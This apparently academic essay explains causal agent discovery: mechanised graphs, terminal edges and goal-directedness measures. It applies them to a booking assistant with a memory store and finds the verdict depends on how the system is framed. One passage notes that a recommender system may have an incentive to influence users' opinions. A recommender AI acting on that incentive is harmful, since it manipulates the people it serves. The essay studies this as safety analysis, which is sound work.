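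The argument doesn't carry over directly, because the assistant's engineers, rather than the assistant itself, drew the boundaries that a blanket could redescribe. For example, the company may rent the model from one firm and the database from another, then sell the two as a single product. These divisions are real, and a graph that ignores who can access what will make bad predictions. But a modeler could redescribe any of them with a blanket. The argument also doesn't favor leaving the store out, since neither the store nor the frozen model maintains itself.

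Without a prior boundary, the modeler chooses how to describe even a single write. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish an ordinary change of state within a model from a change to the model's probabilities. Suppose the assistant picks seats at random until it has a note, and then always follows the note. If the graph includes the store, writing "aisle" changes the value of one variable and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the graph leaves the store out, the same write changes those probabilities, because the chance that the Lisbon request leads to an aisle seat rises from 0.5 to 1. For an organism, López-Díaz and Gershenson would first identify what it maintains and then choose the description that fits.

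An assistant might come closer to drawing its own boundary if it checked its store for contradictions and restored notes that other people had deleted by mistake, because it would then be maintaining something its later behavior depends on. The operator would still provide the weights, servers and search software. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an agent to choose among possible actions, and the success or failure of those choices must matter to its own continuation. If the assistant relies on a bad note, the user gets the wrong seat and the company may lose a customer, but the assistant keeps running as before.

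## How causal agent discovery works

Causal agent discovery starts with a definition of an agent, whereas a Markov blanket separates an inside from an outside whether or not the inside is an agent. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the set of rules by which a system chooses its actions. They turn this definition into a series of experiments and prove that, under five assumptions, the experiments correctly identify the agents.

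For example, a firm sets its price to maximize profit. If it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does so very effectively, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticize an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if its behavior is easy to compress once we assume it has an objective. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock may qualify as an agent.

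### Variables and their rules

The variables in the booking assistant's graph, such as messages and answers, are object-level variables. A mechanised graph pairs each of them with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces the object-level variable from its parents. We write the mechanism variable for $D$ as $\tilde D$. If $D$ is a firm's price, $\tilde D$ is the rule the firm uses to set that price.

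Each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Mechanism variables can also have arrows to one another, which is unusual because causal modelers generally assume that changing one rule leaves the others unchanged. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country, however mountainous. The firm's pricing rule breaks this assumption because the firm adjusts it when customers change how they decide what to buy. Loops are allowed among mechanism variables, since two firms can each adapt to the other, but not among object-level variables.

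An experimenter can intervene at either level. An object-level intervention sets a variable's value once without changing the rule that normally determines it, as when someone changes one note from "aisle" to "window". A mechanism intervention changes the rule itself, and an agent can find out about the change and adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues imagine the same situation repeating many times. A mechanism intervention applies to every repetition, so the agent can learn from it, while an object-level intervention applies to a single repetition after the agent's behavior has settled.

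The procedure takes this division into values and rules as an input. Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum summary of the paper, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), objected that a physical system doesn't come with its variables already divided. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that decides to fight is acting on an inner representation of wanting to protect its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the division follows naturally once we know the object-level variables of a repeated game.

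He was referring to an appendix about a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The derivation begins with two rounds. The program learns from the first pick and its reward, so both affect the rule for the second pick. The modeler then removes the first pick and reward from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward rule to the second round's picking rule. Merging the two picking rules into one variable and the two reward rules into another produces a mechanised graph in which the picking rule responds to the reward rule.

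This works well for a bandit, whose rounds are obvious. For other systems, someone has to decide what counts as a round. A language model's round could be a call, a conversation or a training run, and a rule that stays fixed over a thousand conversations may change in the next training run.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse's choice to go left or right ($D$) affects where it ends up ($X$), which affects whether it gets cheese ($U$), so the object-level graph is $D \to X \to U$. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse must choose without seeing it.

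Let $p$ be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and $q$ the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

If the mouse goes left, the probability is 0.30, so a mouse that has learned the odds goes right. The table shows the effects of several mechanism interventions. The first row is the paper's starting point, and the other probabilities come from the same formula.

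| Chance of slipping | Chance the cheese is on the right | Gets cheese by going right | Gets cheese by going left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

The mouse's rule changes if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left most of the time, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If the experimenter does both, the mouse goes right as before, so the procedure has to change one rule while holding the others fixed. The last row shows that a small intervention can fail to reveal what the mouse cares about. The mouse cares just as much about the cheese, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 isn't enough to change what it does.

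Object-level interventions do not change the mouse's rule. If the experimenter waits until the mouse's behavior has settled and then lifts it onto the left square once, it will still go right the next time.

### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

The first algorithm finds every arrow in the mechanised graph by experiment.

1. Choose two variables, such as $\tilde U$ (where the cheese tends to be) and $\tilde D$ (the mouse's rule).
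2. Fix all the other variables, at both levels, by intervention.
3. Change $\tilde U$ and see whether $\tilde D$ changes. If it does for any setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.
4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables.

The mouse's graph has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs, and seven of them get an arrow. Two are the object-level arrows, and three connect the rules to their own variables. The other two, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, show that the mouse's rule responds to the ice and to the position of the cheese. The algorithm stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a rule, so the modeler has to remove any such arrow first, as in the bandit example.

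In a reply under his forum post, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but each pair may need many experiments. With ten variables that each take two values, there are 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other eight variables have 256 possible combinations of settings. A rule usually has far more than two possible settings, which makes the number of combinations much larger.

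### Terminal edges

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably values only the cheese. The algorithm distinguishes the two by cutting variables off from their children with structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, the experimenter could cut $D$ off from its child $X$ by replacing the ice with a machine that puts the mouse on the right square whatever the mouse chooses.

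An arrow $\tilde Y \to \tilde V$ between two mechanism variables is a **terminal edge** if it meets both of these conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde Y$ after structural mechanism interventions on the children of $Y$ have removed all of $Y$'s effects on them.
2. $\tilde V$ does not respond to $\tilde Y$ after structural mechanism interventions on the children of $V$ have removed all of $V$'s effects on them.

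There may be several ways to cut a variable off from its children. For condition 1, the algorithm needs to find a response under only one of them. For condition 2, there must be no response under any of them. In symbols, if $c$ is a way of cutting off $V$'s children and $r$ is a setting of the remaining rules, condition 2 requires

$$P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde Y = y, c, r)) = P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde Y = y', c, r))$$

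for every $c$, $r$, $y$ and $y'$.

Condition 1 tests whether $Y$ matters for its own sake. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails this test. The mouse's position has only one child, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Suppose the experimenter cuts that link by giving the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it stands. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so its rule stops responding to the ice.

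Condition 2 tests whether $V$'s rule adapts because of what $V$ brings about. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes because, once the machine decides where the mouse goes, the mouse has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. The arrow also meets condition 1, since $U$ has no children and there is nothing to cut, so it is a terminal edge.

A rule can respond to another rule and still fail condition 2. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system trained to maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Suppose engineers fitted this predictor to past users' data. If people reacted differently to content, the engineers would have ended up with a different predictor, so the predictor's rule responds to the rule for people's reactions. But it would respond in the same way if nothing used the predictions. The arrow between the two rules therefore isn't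 terminal, and it gives no reason to call the prediction a decision. The arrow still matters for safety, because the recommender's own rule responds to the predictor's, and so indirectly to how content changes people's opinions. An earlier analysis, which used a graph without mechanism variables, had concluded that such a recommender had no incentive to influence those opinions.

Condition 2 will also determine how the method labels the booking assistant's store.

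### Algorithm 2: from arrows to agents

The second algorithm needs no further experiments. For every terminal edge $\tilde Y \to \tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $Y$ a utility, meaning an outcome that some agent values for its own sake. It labels everything else a chance variable. It then groups the decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through a chain, and treats each group as one agent.

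In the mouse example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable, so there is one agent. If a program makes two decisions in a row to increase the same utility, both belong to one agent. If three variables form a simple chain and none of their rules changes in response to another rule, the algorithm finds no agents.

### The assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct labels and groups if five assumptions hold. In plain words:

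1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which the decisions can affect the utilities, and no other agent shares any of them.
2. Every agent does the best it can for its own utilities in every situation, including after any mechanism intervention, and takes into account what other agents will do.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
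4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can change any variable's rule to any deterministic function of its parents, and the agents can adapt to the change.

*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that some interesting systems break assumption 1. For example, the algorithm identifies two agents with a shared utility as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices directly affect only another agent's utility.

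Assumption 2 is the least likely to hold for a deployed language model, because the model would have to respond optimally to every change in how the world works. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models used their capabilities to pursue a given goal. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Newer models may do better, but any lapse would still violate assumption 2.

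*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also provides evidence against assumption 3. It reports tests of an agent in controlled variations of its environment. The agent coped well with variations that left the task equally difficult, but goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task affected its behavior. An agent that satisfied assumption 3 would ignore such cues.

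Assumption 5 is hard to satisfy because a language model's rule covers every prompt it could receive. The operator can easily change what the booking software does with the model's answers, but can't set the model's rule to an arbitrary function.

The method can find a decision under weaker conditions. The graph must include a utility, or a variable on the causal path to one, important enough to affect the agent's behavior. Some mechanism intervention must also change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to it. These conditions are more realistic for a language model, but they don't rule out false positives. A negative result is also uncertain, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong intervention or given the model no way to detect it.

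Another response is to relax the assumption that agents optimize. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed the mechanised games on which *Discovering Agents* builds. In its framework, the modeler specifies how agents choose their decision rules. An agent might always pick a best response, or it might accept any rule whose expected utility is within some margin of the best. The second option would suit a language model better. But the proof in *Discovering Agents* covers only agents that optimize, and Hammond and colleagues start from a game in which the modeler has already labeled the decisions, utilities and agents.

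### Why a frozen policy is not an agent

Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

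Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy on its own. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

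Everitt made a similar point when Carey asked about the spinal reflex. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents" such as humans, who are agents in their own right because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

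A frozen language model is harder to classify than a thermostat because it can respond to an explanation. Suppose an airline swaps its seat codes, so that the code for an aisle seat now books a window seat. If nobody tells the booking assistant, it won't adapt, just like the thermostat, and will keep sending the old code. If the operator adds a line about the swap to every prompt, the assistant will probably send the right code.

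Whether the model's rule has changed depends on the graph. If the notice has its own object-level variable, the model turns prompts into answers exactly as before and has just received a different prompt. Its rule is unchanged, so this experiment gives no sign of an agent. A modeler could instead leave the notice out of the graph and treat it as the way the experimenter makes the model aware of the new codes. Then the rule that leads from the user's message to the booking changes because of what the booking brings about, so the same software, with the same notice in its prompt, counts as an agent.

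MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later wrote in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation comes in degrees and happens on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. They rate language models highly on the relevant kind of adaptation, because models learn a great deal from humans in training and can be taught some things in the prompt. On this view, one could measure how quickly and how well the booking assistant adapts to the new codes, with and without the notice.

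### Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

Another approach measures how much a system's behavior looks like the pursuit of a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it is pursuing a given utility with some level of competence, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

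$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behavior we would expect from a system that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In one example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

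This measure gives a score instead of a yes or no, and it doesn't require the modeler to divide the variables into values and rules. It also treats frozen policies differently, scoring a mouse that learned to find cheese but can no longer learn as highly as one that still adapts, provided they behave the same way in the situations they meet. Because the score depends only on behavior in those situations, it can fail to distinguish a goal from another that usually goes with it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish the two.

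The modeler must still choose which variables to include. If the goal-directedness measure can use any utility over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. If the modeler leaves out the outcome a system is pursuing, the system's score may be misleadingly low.

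Other researchers look inside the system as well. The 2026 evaluation of a language model agent used probes to test whether information about the agent's goal could be read from the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that a system needs a causal model of its environment to perform robustly when conditions change. If so, adaptation should leave some trace inside a system, although the trace needn't all be in one place.

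### Labels instead of a boundary

Algorithm 2 labels variables and groups some of them into agents, but these groups don't mark the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The mouse's group, for example, contains its choice and whether it gets the cheese, but not its position. A boundary around that group would put the outcome inside the mouse and the mouse's position outside.

A modeler needs at least two more rules to get a boundary from the labels. The first specifies which labeled variables belong inside, for example that decisions do and utilities don't. The second determines which chance variables belong inside, because the label "chance" covers everything from the ice on the floor to any part of the mouse that doesn't itself make a decision. The modeler also has to decide whether the process that created the agent counts as part of it, since a frozen policy may be an agent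 only in combination with its training. MacDermott and colleagues list separation from the environment, such as by a cell wall or skin, as a dimension of agency distinct from adaptation.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address the related question of when several agents form a larger one. They note that earlier causal definitions, including that of Kenton and colleagues, formally covered only individual agents. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This test could help decide whether two language models that work together are one agent. It helps less with a part that takes no actions of its own, because it measures how well the group's actions fit a goal.

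The labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the modeler leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph. The mouse's rule still responds to the ice, and the mouse's position no longer has any children, so the algorithm labels the position a utility. The mouse now appears to value being on the right. If the modeler instead leaves out the mouse's choice, the algorithm labels the position a decision. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left lowers the probability that the mouse ends up on the right from 0.75 to 0.25, and the algorithm now attributes this change to the rule for the position. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a thermometer, and they consider each labeling reasonable for its own set of variables.

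The abstract of the journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". According to the 2022 paper, the level of detail may even affect whether the algorithm finds an agent at all. In the forum discussion, however, Kenton expected that describing a system in less detail would usually preserve whether an agent is present, but not the number of agents or which variables are decisions and utilities. He said he had no results on this yet. Even if he is right, two reasonable descriptions of the booking assistant could both include an agent but differ in which variables are its decisions.

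## Running causal agent discovery on a model with a store

Causal agent discovery looks for rules that adapt, and an assistant that makes one booking from one note has nothing to adapt to. Suppose it makes thousands of bookings, and after each one the software records in the memory store how well the answer worked. The model's weights stay frozen, so anything the assistant learns between bookings is in the store.

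Researchers have built systems that learn this way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a frozen-weights agent that keeps verdicts on its past work, along with later corrections, in an external memory. Running on the model Mistral Large, it succeeded at the first try 2.6 times as often as a baseline with ordinary document retrieval. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach to each stored memory a number $Q$ that estimates how useful it is. After each task with reward $r$, the software updates the number by

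$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far one result can move the estimate.

### An assistant that keeps score

The booking assistant can use a simpler store. Its answer $A$ is 1 for an aisle seat and 0 for a window seat. The seat the user gets is $X$, which matches the answer 90% of the time because the airline sometimes changes the seat. The reward $U$ is 1 if she gets the seat she prefers and 0 otherwise. For now, all users prefer the same seat, and the rule for $U$, written $\tilde U$, specifies which one. An experimenter therefore changes the preference by changing $\tilde U$.

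The store keeps a tally for each answer, which is the average reward that followed it. The frozen model gives answer 1 only if that answer's tally exceeds answer 0's by more than 0.1, and otherwise gives answer 0. In 10% of the learning bookings it answers at random so that it tries both, and it stops doing this once learning is over. All the results below are calculations for this example.

If users prefer the aisle, the tallies settle near 0.9 for answer 1 and 0.1 for answer 0, and the assistant always books the aisle. The margin of 0.1 keeps chance differences in the tallies from deciding the choice. If the two answers are equally good, each earning a reward half the time, the tallies still won't match exactly after 10,000 bookings, because the model has tried answer 1 only about 500 times. But the chance that answer 1 leads by more than 0.1 is less than one in 100,000. Without the margin,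 the assistant would pick answer 1 about half the time by chance, breaking the method's assumption that agents don't switch between equally good rules.

The margin also keeps the assistant from optimizing in every situation, which the proof requires. If the airline changed seats so often that $X$ matched the answer only 52% of the time, answer 1 would still be slightly better for users who prefer the aisle, with tallies of 0.52 and 0.48, but the assistant would give answer 0. It does respond to large changes, which is enough for the method to find a decision.

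### Frame 1: no variable for the store

The simplest graph is $A \to X \to U$, which has the same shape as the graph for the mouse on the ice. Each variable has a rule. Since $A$ has no parents, its rule $\tilde A$ is how often the assistant gives each answer once it has finished learning. The experimenter changes the other rules from the first booking onward and waits for the tallies to settle.

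| Preferred seat | How the answer affects the seat | Tally for answer 1 | Tally for answer 0 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle | matches 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | always 1 |
| window | matches 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | always 0 |
| aisle | matches 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | always 0 |
| aisle | no effect, seat is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | always 0 |
| window | no effect, seat is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | always 0 |

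Changing the preferred seat changes the answer from always 1 to always 0, so there is an edge from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde A$. The reward has no children to cut off, so the experimenter only has to make the seat independent of the answer and see whether the edge disappears. It does, and is therefore terminal, because the tallies then tie and the assistant keeps giving answer 0 whichever seat users prefer.

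An arrow also runs from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde A$, because the answer changes when the airline starts giving most users the opposite seat. But if the reward no longer depends on the seat, the tallies are equal whatever the airline does, so this arrow isn't terminal. Causal agent discovery therefore labels the answer a decision, the reward a utility and the seat a chance variable, and finds one agent.

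The store has no variable of its own here, but the agent's rule $\tilde A$ depends on it. Without the store, the frozen model would give the same answer whatever users preferred, and no arrow would reach $\tilde A$. The store is therefore part of the agent's rule, so this frame supports drawing the agent's boundary to include the store.

A tester who changed the preference partway through, rather than from the start, could easily miss the agent. If users switched from aisle to window after 10,000 bookings, old results would dominate the tallies, and the assistant would need about 7,800 more bookings to change its answer. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts by intervening on different timescales, and this assistant would do badly on all but the longest. The update rule in *MemRL* gives old results less and less weight. With this rule and $\alpha = 0.1$, the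 assistant would switch in fewer than 20 bookings, going by expected values, but its estimates would never settle. Zhang and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate is eventually at most $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the reward. If the reward is a coin toss, the typical error could be up to 0.11, so a margin of 0.1 would no longer prevent switches due to luck.

### Frame 2: the store's recommendation as a variable

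Another modeler might include the store in the graph by adding a variable $M$ for its recommendation, which is 1 if answer 1's tally leads by more than 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The graph is then $M \to A \to X \to U$. She should not add the tallies as well, because Kenton and colleagues advise against including variables whose values can rule each other out, and tied tallies rule out a recommendation of 1.

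The answer's rule is now the rule by which the model turns a recommendation into an answer. Outside the random trials, the model follows the recommendation. Its weights are frozen, so the rule stays the same whichever seat users prefer and whatever the airline does. No arrow therefore reaches $\tilde A$, so the answer is not a decision.

The store's recommendation $M$ has no parents in this graph, so its rule $\tilde M$ is how often the store recommends each answer after learning. It recommends 1 when users prefer the aisle and 0 when they prefer the window, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde M$. This makes $M$ look like the obvious candidate for a decision.

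To check, the experimenter cuts the recommendation off from its only child, the answer, by making the model ignore the store and toss a coin. The coin picks each answer half the time, so data is collected on both. If users prefer the aisle, the tallies still settle at 0.9 and 0.1, and the store still recommends 1. If users prefer the window, the tallies are reversed and the store recommends 0. The recommendation depends on the preference even when nothing acts on the recommendation, so the edge is not terminal.

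The other arrows into the store's rule fail in the same way. The answers the model tries and what the airline does with them can both affect the tallies, even when the model ignores the recommendation. With no terminal edges, the algorithm labels all four variables as chance variables and finds no agent that the store could be inside or outside.

In Frame 1, the experimenter cuts the link between the answer and the seat, which leaves the store with nothing useful to learn. In Frame 2, she cuts the link between the recommendation and the answer. The store still learns as well as before, because its scores for answers don't depend on who or what chose them.

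A different store could pass the test. Suppose it contains two notes, one recommending each answer, and keeps a tally for each *note* instead of each answer. The software retrieves the note with the better tally, with the same margin, and makes its random choices between notes. As long as the model follows the notes, both kinds of store end up with tallies of 0.9 and 0.1. But if the model ignores the notes and tosses a coin, both notes earn 0.5, and the store recommends 0 whichever seat users prefer. The edge into the store's rule is now terminal. The recommendation becomes a decision, and the frozen model becomes a chance variable through which the recommendation affects the store's reward. *MemRL* also scores each memory by what happens after the software retrieves it. Testing the real MemRL system could still give a different result, because its tasks vary in difficulty and its retrieval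 also depends on similarity between texts.

### The store's write code as its rule

So far, $\tilde M$ has stood for how often the store recommends each answer. An engineer might instead use $\tilde M$ for the store's write code, the few lines of software that update the tallies, which seems just as natural and is easier to inspect. Because this code never changes, a change in the preferred seat then affects the recommendation $M$ directly, through an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $M$, rather than through $\tilde M$.

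In a mechanised graph, each object-level variable must have exactly one rule pointing to it. Here the recommendation has four: the write code, the users' preference, the airline's handling of seats and the model's answering rule. Algorithm 1 checks this requirement and stops with an error instead of returning a graph.

Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to be fully clear about how to measure and change every variable, including every rule. "The store's rule" doesn't meet this standard until the modeler specifies whether it means the code or the settled recommendation. The method works with the settled recommendation and rejects the graph that uses the code. This helps catch badly drawn graphs, but it doesn't help the modeler choose between valid ones.

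### Frame 3: retraining the model

Frame 3 has the same variables as Frame 2, but after each change to a rule, the developers retrain the model's weights until its answers earn as much reward as possible. This follows Kenton and colleagues' view that a learned policy may be an agent only together with the process that trained it.

The experimenter holds the store's recommendation rule fixed and changes the preferred seat from aisle to window. The retrained model switches from answer 1 to answer 0. If she then makes the seat independent of the answer, every answering rule earns the same reward, so training does not favor a different one. The edge from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde A$ is terminal, so the answer is a decision again.

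The recommendation still changes with the preference even when the model chooses at random, so the edge into the store's rule is still not terminal. The algorithm labels $M$ a chance variable that the agent can observe before it decides, which is most naturally read as placing the store in the environment.

The retrained model doesn't need the recommendation, because all users prefer the same seat during each round of training and the weights can learn which seat it is. The arrow from $M$ to $A$ stays in the graph because the algorithm also tests rules that the model would not learn by itself, including following the store.

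| Frame | Variables | What adapts | Labels | Place of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$, $X$, $U$ | the assistant's answers, through the store | $A$ decision, $U$ utility | inside the agent's rule |
| 2 | $M$, $A$, $X$, $U$ | the store's recommendation | all chance variables | no agent |
| 3 | $M$, $A$, $X$, $U$ | the recommendation, and the weights through retraining | $A$ decision, $U$ utility, $M$ chance | environment |

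A defender of the method could reasonably object to including Frame 3, because it covers a larger system, the assistant together with its developers and their training runs, and so may be expected to give a different verdict. But Frames 1 and 2 describe the same software over the same bookings. They give the same predictions about which seat the assistant will book, even after someone sets the store's recommendation by hand (in Frame 1, this counts as changing the answer's rule). The method finds an agent that includes the store in one of these frames and no agent in the other, so the test doesn't give a determinate verdict.

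### Why the labels change

As with the mouse, the labels depend on which variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example has a designer's blueprint $B$, the thermometer $T$ built from it, and the correctness of its reading $C$. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if she leaves out correctness. In the second case, the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

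The rule $\tilde T$ differs between these graphs even though its symbol is the same. With the blueprint included, $\tilde T$ describes how a blueprint becomes a thermometer. Without it, $\tilde T$ describes which thermometers people end up with. The same thing happens to $\tilde A$ in the booking assistant. In Frame 2 it describes how a recommendation becomes an answer, and in Frame 1 it describes which answers users end up getting. The joint policy in *MemRL* shows both at once:

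$$\pi(a \mid s, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{m} \mu(m \mid s, \mathcal{M})\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, m).$$

Here $s$ is the request, $\mathcal{M}$ is the store, $\mu$ is the rule for retrieving a memory $m$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the frozen model's rule for answering with that memory in its prompt. Frame 1 represents the left side as a single variable, which changes as the store is updated. Frame 2 splits it into the factors on the right, and the model's factor never changes.

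The thermometer example doesn't fully explain what happens to the assistant. Leaving out the blueprint moves the decision to the thermometer, so both graphs contain one, whereas adding the recommendation to the assistant's graph removes its only decision without creating another. Kenton had expected that describing a system in less detail would preserve whether it contains an agent, and Frames 1 and 2 are a counterexample. One could reply that Frame 2 splits a learner in two and that the algorithm then fails to find it in either half. That may well be right, but the algorithm has no check against splitting a learner this way.

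The rules in all three frames summarize thousands of bookings, so the modeler has to merge those bookings into one, as Kenton and colleagues did with the rounds of the bandit algorithm. Observing a merged rule means observing it in the latest booking, while intervening on it means setting it in every booking. In Frame 2, the model tossed the coin throughout learning, not only in the last booking, which is why the coin toss gave the store such good data.

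If a modeler doesn't merge the bookings, she can draw a separate recommendation, answer, seat and reward for each one, with arrows from one booking's answer and reward to the next booking's recommendation. All the learning then happens among ordinary variables, while the write code and the model's answering rule stay the same, so no rule adapts and there is no agent. In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) draws a bandit learner in two ways, once as a process that updates its policy at every step and once as an agent that has finished learning. He compares the first drawing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's physical stance, which describes a system by its physical workings, and the second to Dennett's intentional stance, which describes it by its beliefs and desires. His thesis aims to formalize the step from the first to the second. For the assistant, that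 step is merging the bookings, and it also determines where the learned information goes. The information ends up in the store's rule if the merged diagram has a store variable, and otherwise in the answer's rule.

In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that the division between ordinary variables and rules is arbitrary. In their recommender example, the system's model of its user is an ordinary variable, although he thinks it is clearly a rule. Similarly, the store's contents are part of a rule in Frame 1 and an ordinary variable in Frame 2.

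Leventov also objected to the assumption that rules stay fixed within a single episode, because people can change their policy in response to one event. The tallies avoid this problem because one more booking hardly changes them after 10,000, but the original assistant may save a note after a single message and book differently from then on. If the note is part of the answer's rule, as in Frame 1, an ordinary variable has changed a rule, and the algorithm doesn't accept arrows from ordinary variables to rules.

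**The actor and the critic.** The original paper's closest example to a model with a store is a two-part learning program. The *critic* estimates the reward for each possible action, and the *actor* uses these estimates to choose one. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor the utility $Y$, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic the utility $-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate matches the actual reward $R$. With all these variables in the graph, the algorithm finds two agents. A graph with fewer variables contains one agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate.

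The store resembles the critic, since its tallies are estimates of the reward for each answer. But the critic adapts to the goal of making accurate estimates, while the store's code can only average. If the operator wanted estimates that err on the low side, the critic would learn to produce them and the store would go on averaging. So describing each system in more detail gives two agents for the actor and critic, but none for the assistant. Leventov preferred to describe the actor and critic as a single agent, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice. Describing the assistant in the same way gives Frame 1.

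### Training the model to write notes

In the frames so far, fixed software writes to the store, but many assistants write their own notes, and developers can train them to do it well. Suppose half of users prefer one seat and half prefer the other, and each user states her preference in a first message. The model receives that message when it writes a note $N$, but when it later books a seat, it receives only the store's contents. The store now keeps the note instead of tallies, so the relevant part of the graph is $N \to M \to A \to X \to U$. As in Frame 3, the developers retrain the model after every change to a rule.

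The experimenter makes the model's answering step follow the note and then reverses the reward, so that the model earns 1 for giving a user the seat she doesn't want. Copying the stated preference into the note used to earn 0.9 on average and now earns 0.1, so training changes the writing rule to write the opposite seat. If the store replaces every note with a coin toss, all writing rules earn 0.5, and reversing the reward gives no incentive to change the rule. The edge from the reward's rule to the writing rule is terminal, so writing is a decision.

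Answering is also a decision by the test in Frame 3. Both decisions have terminal edges from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns them to one agent. The store's content is a chance variable between the agent's two decisions.

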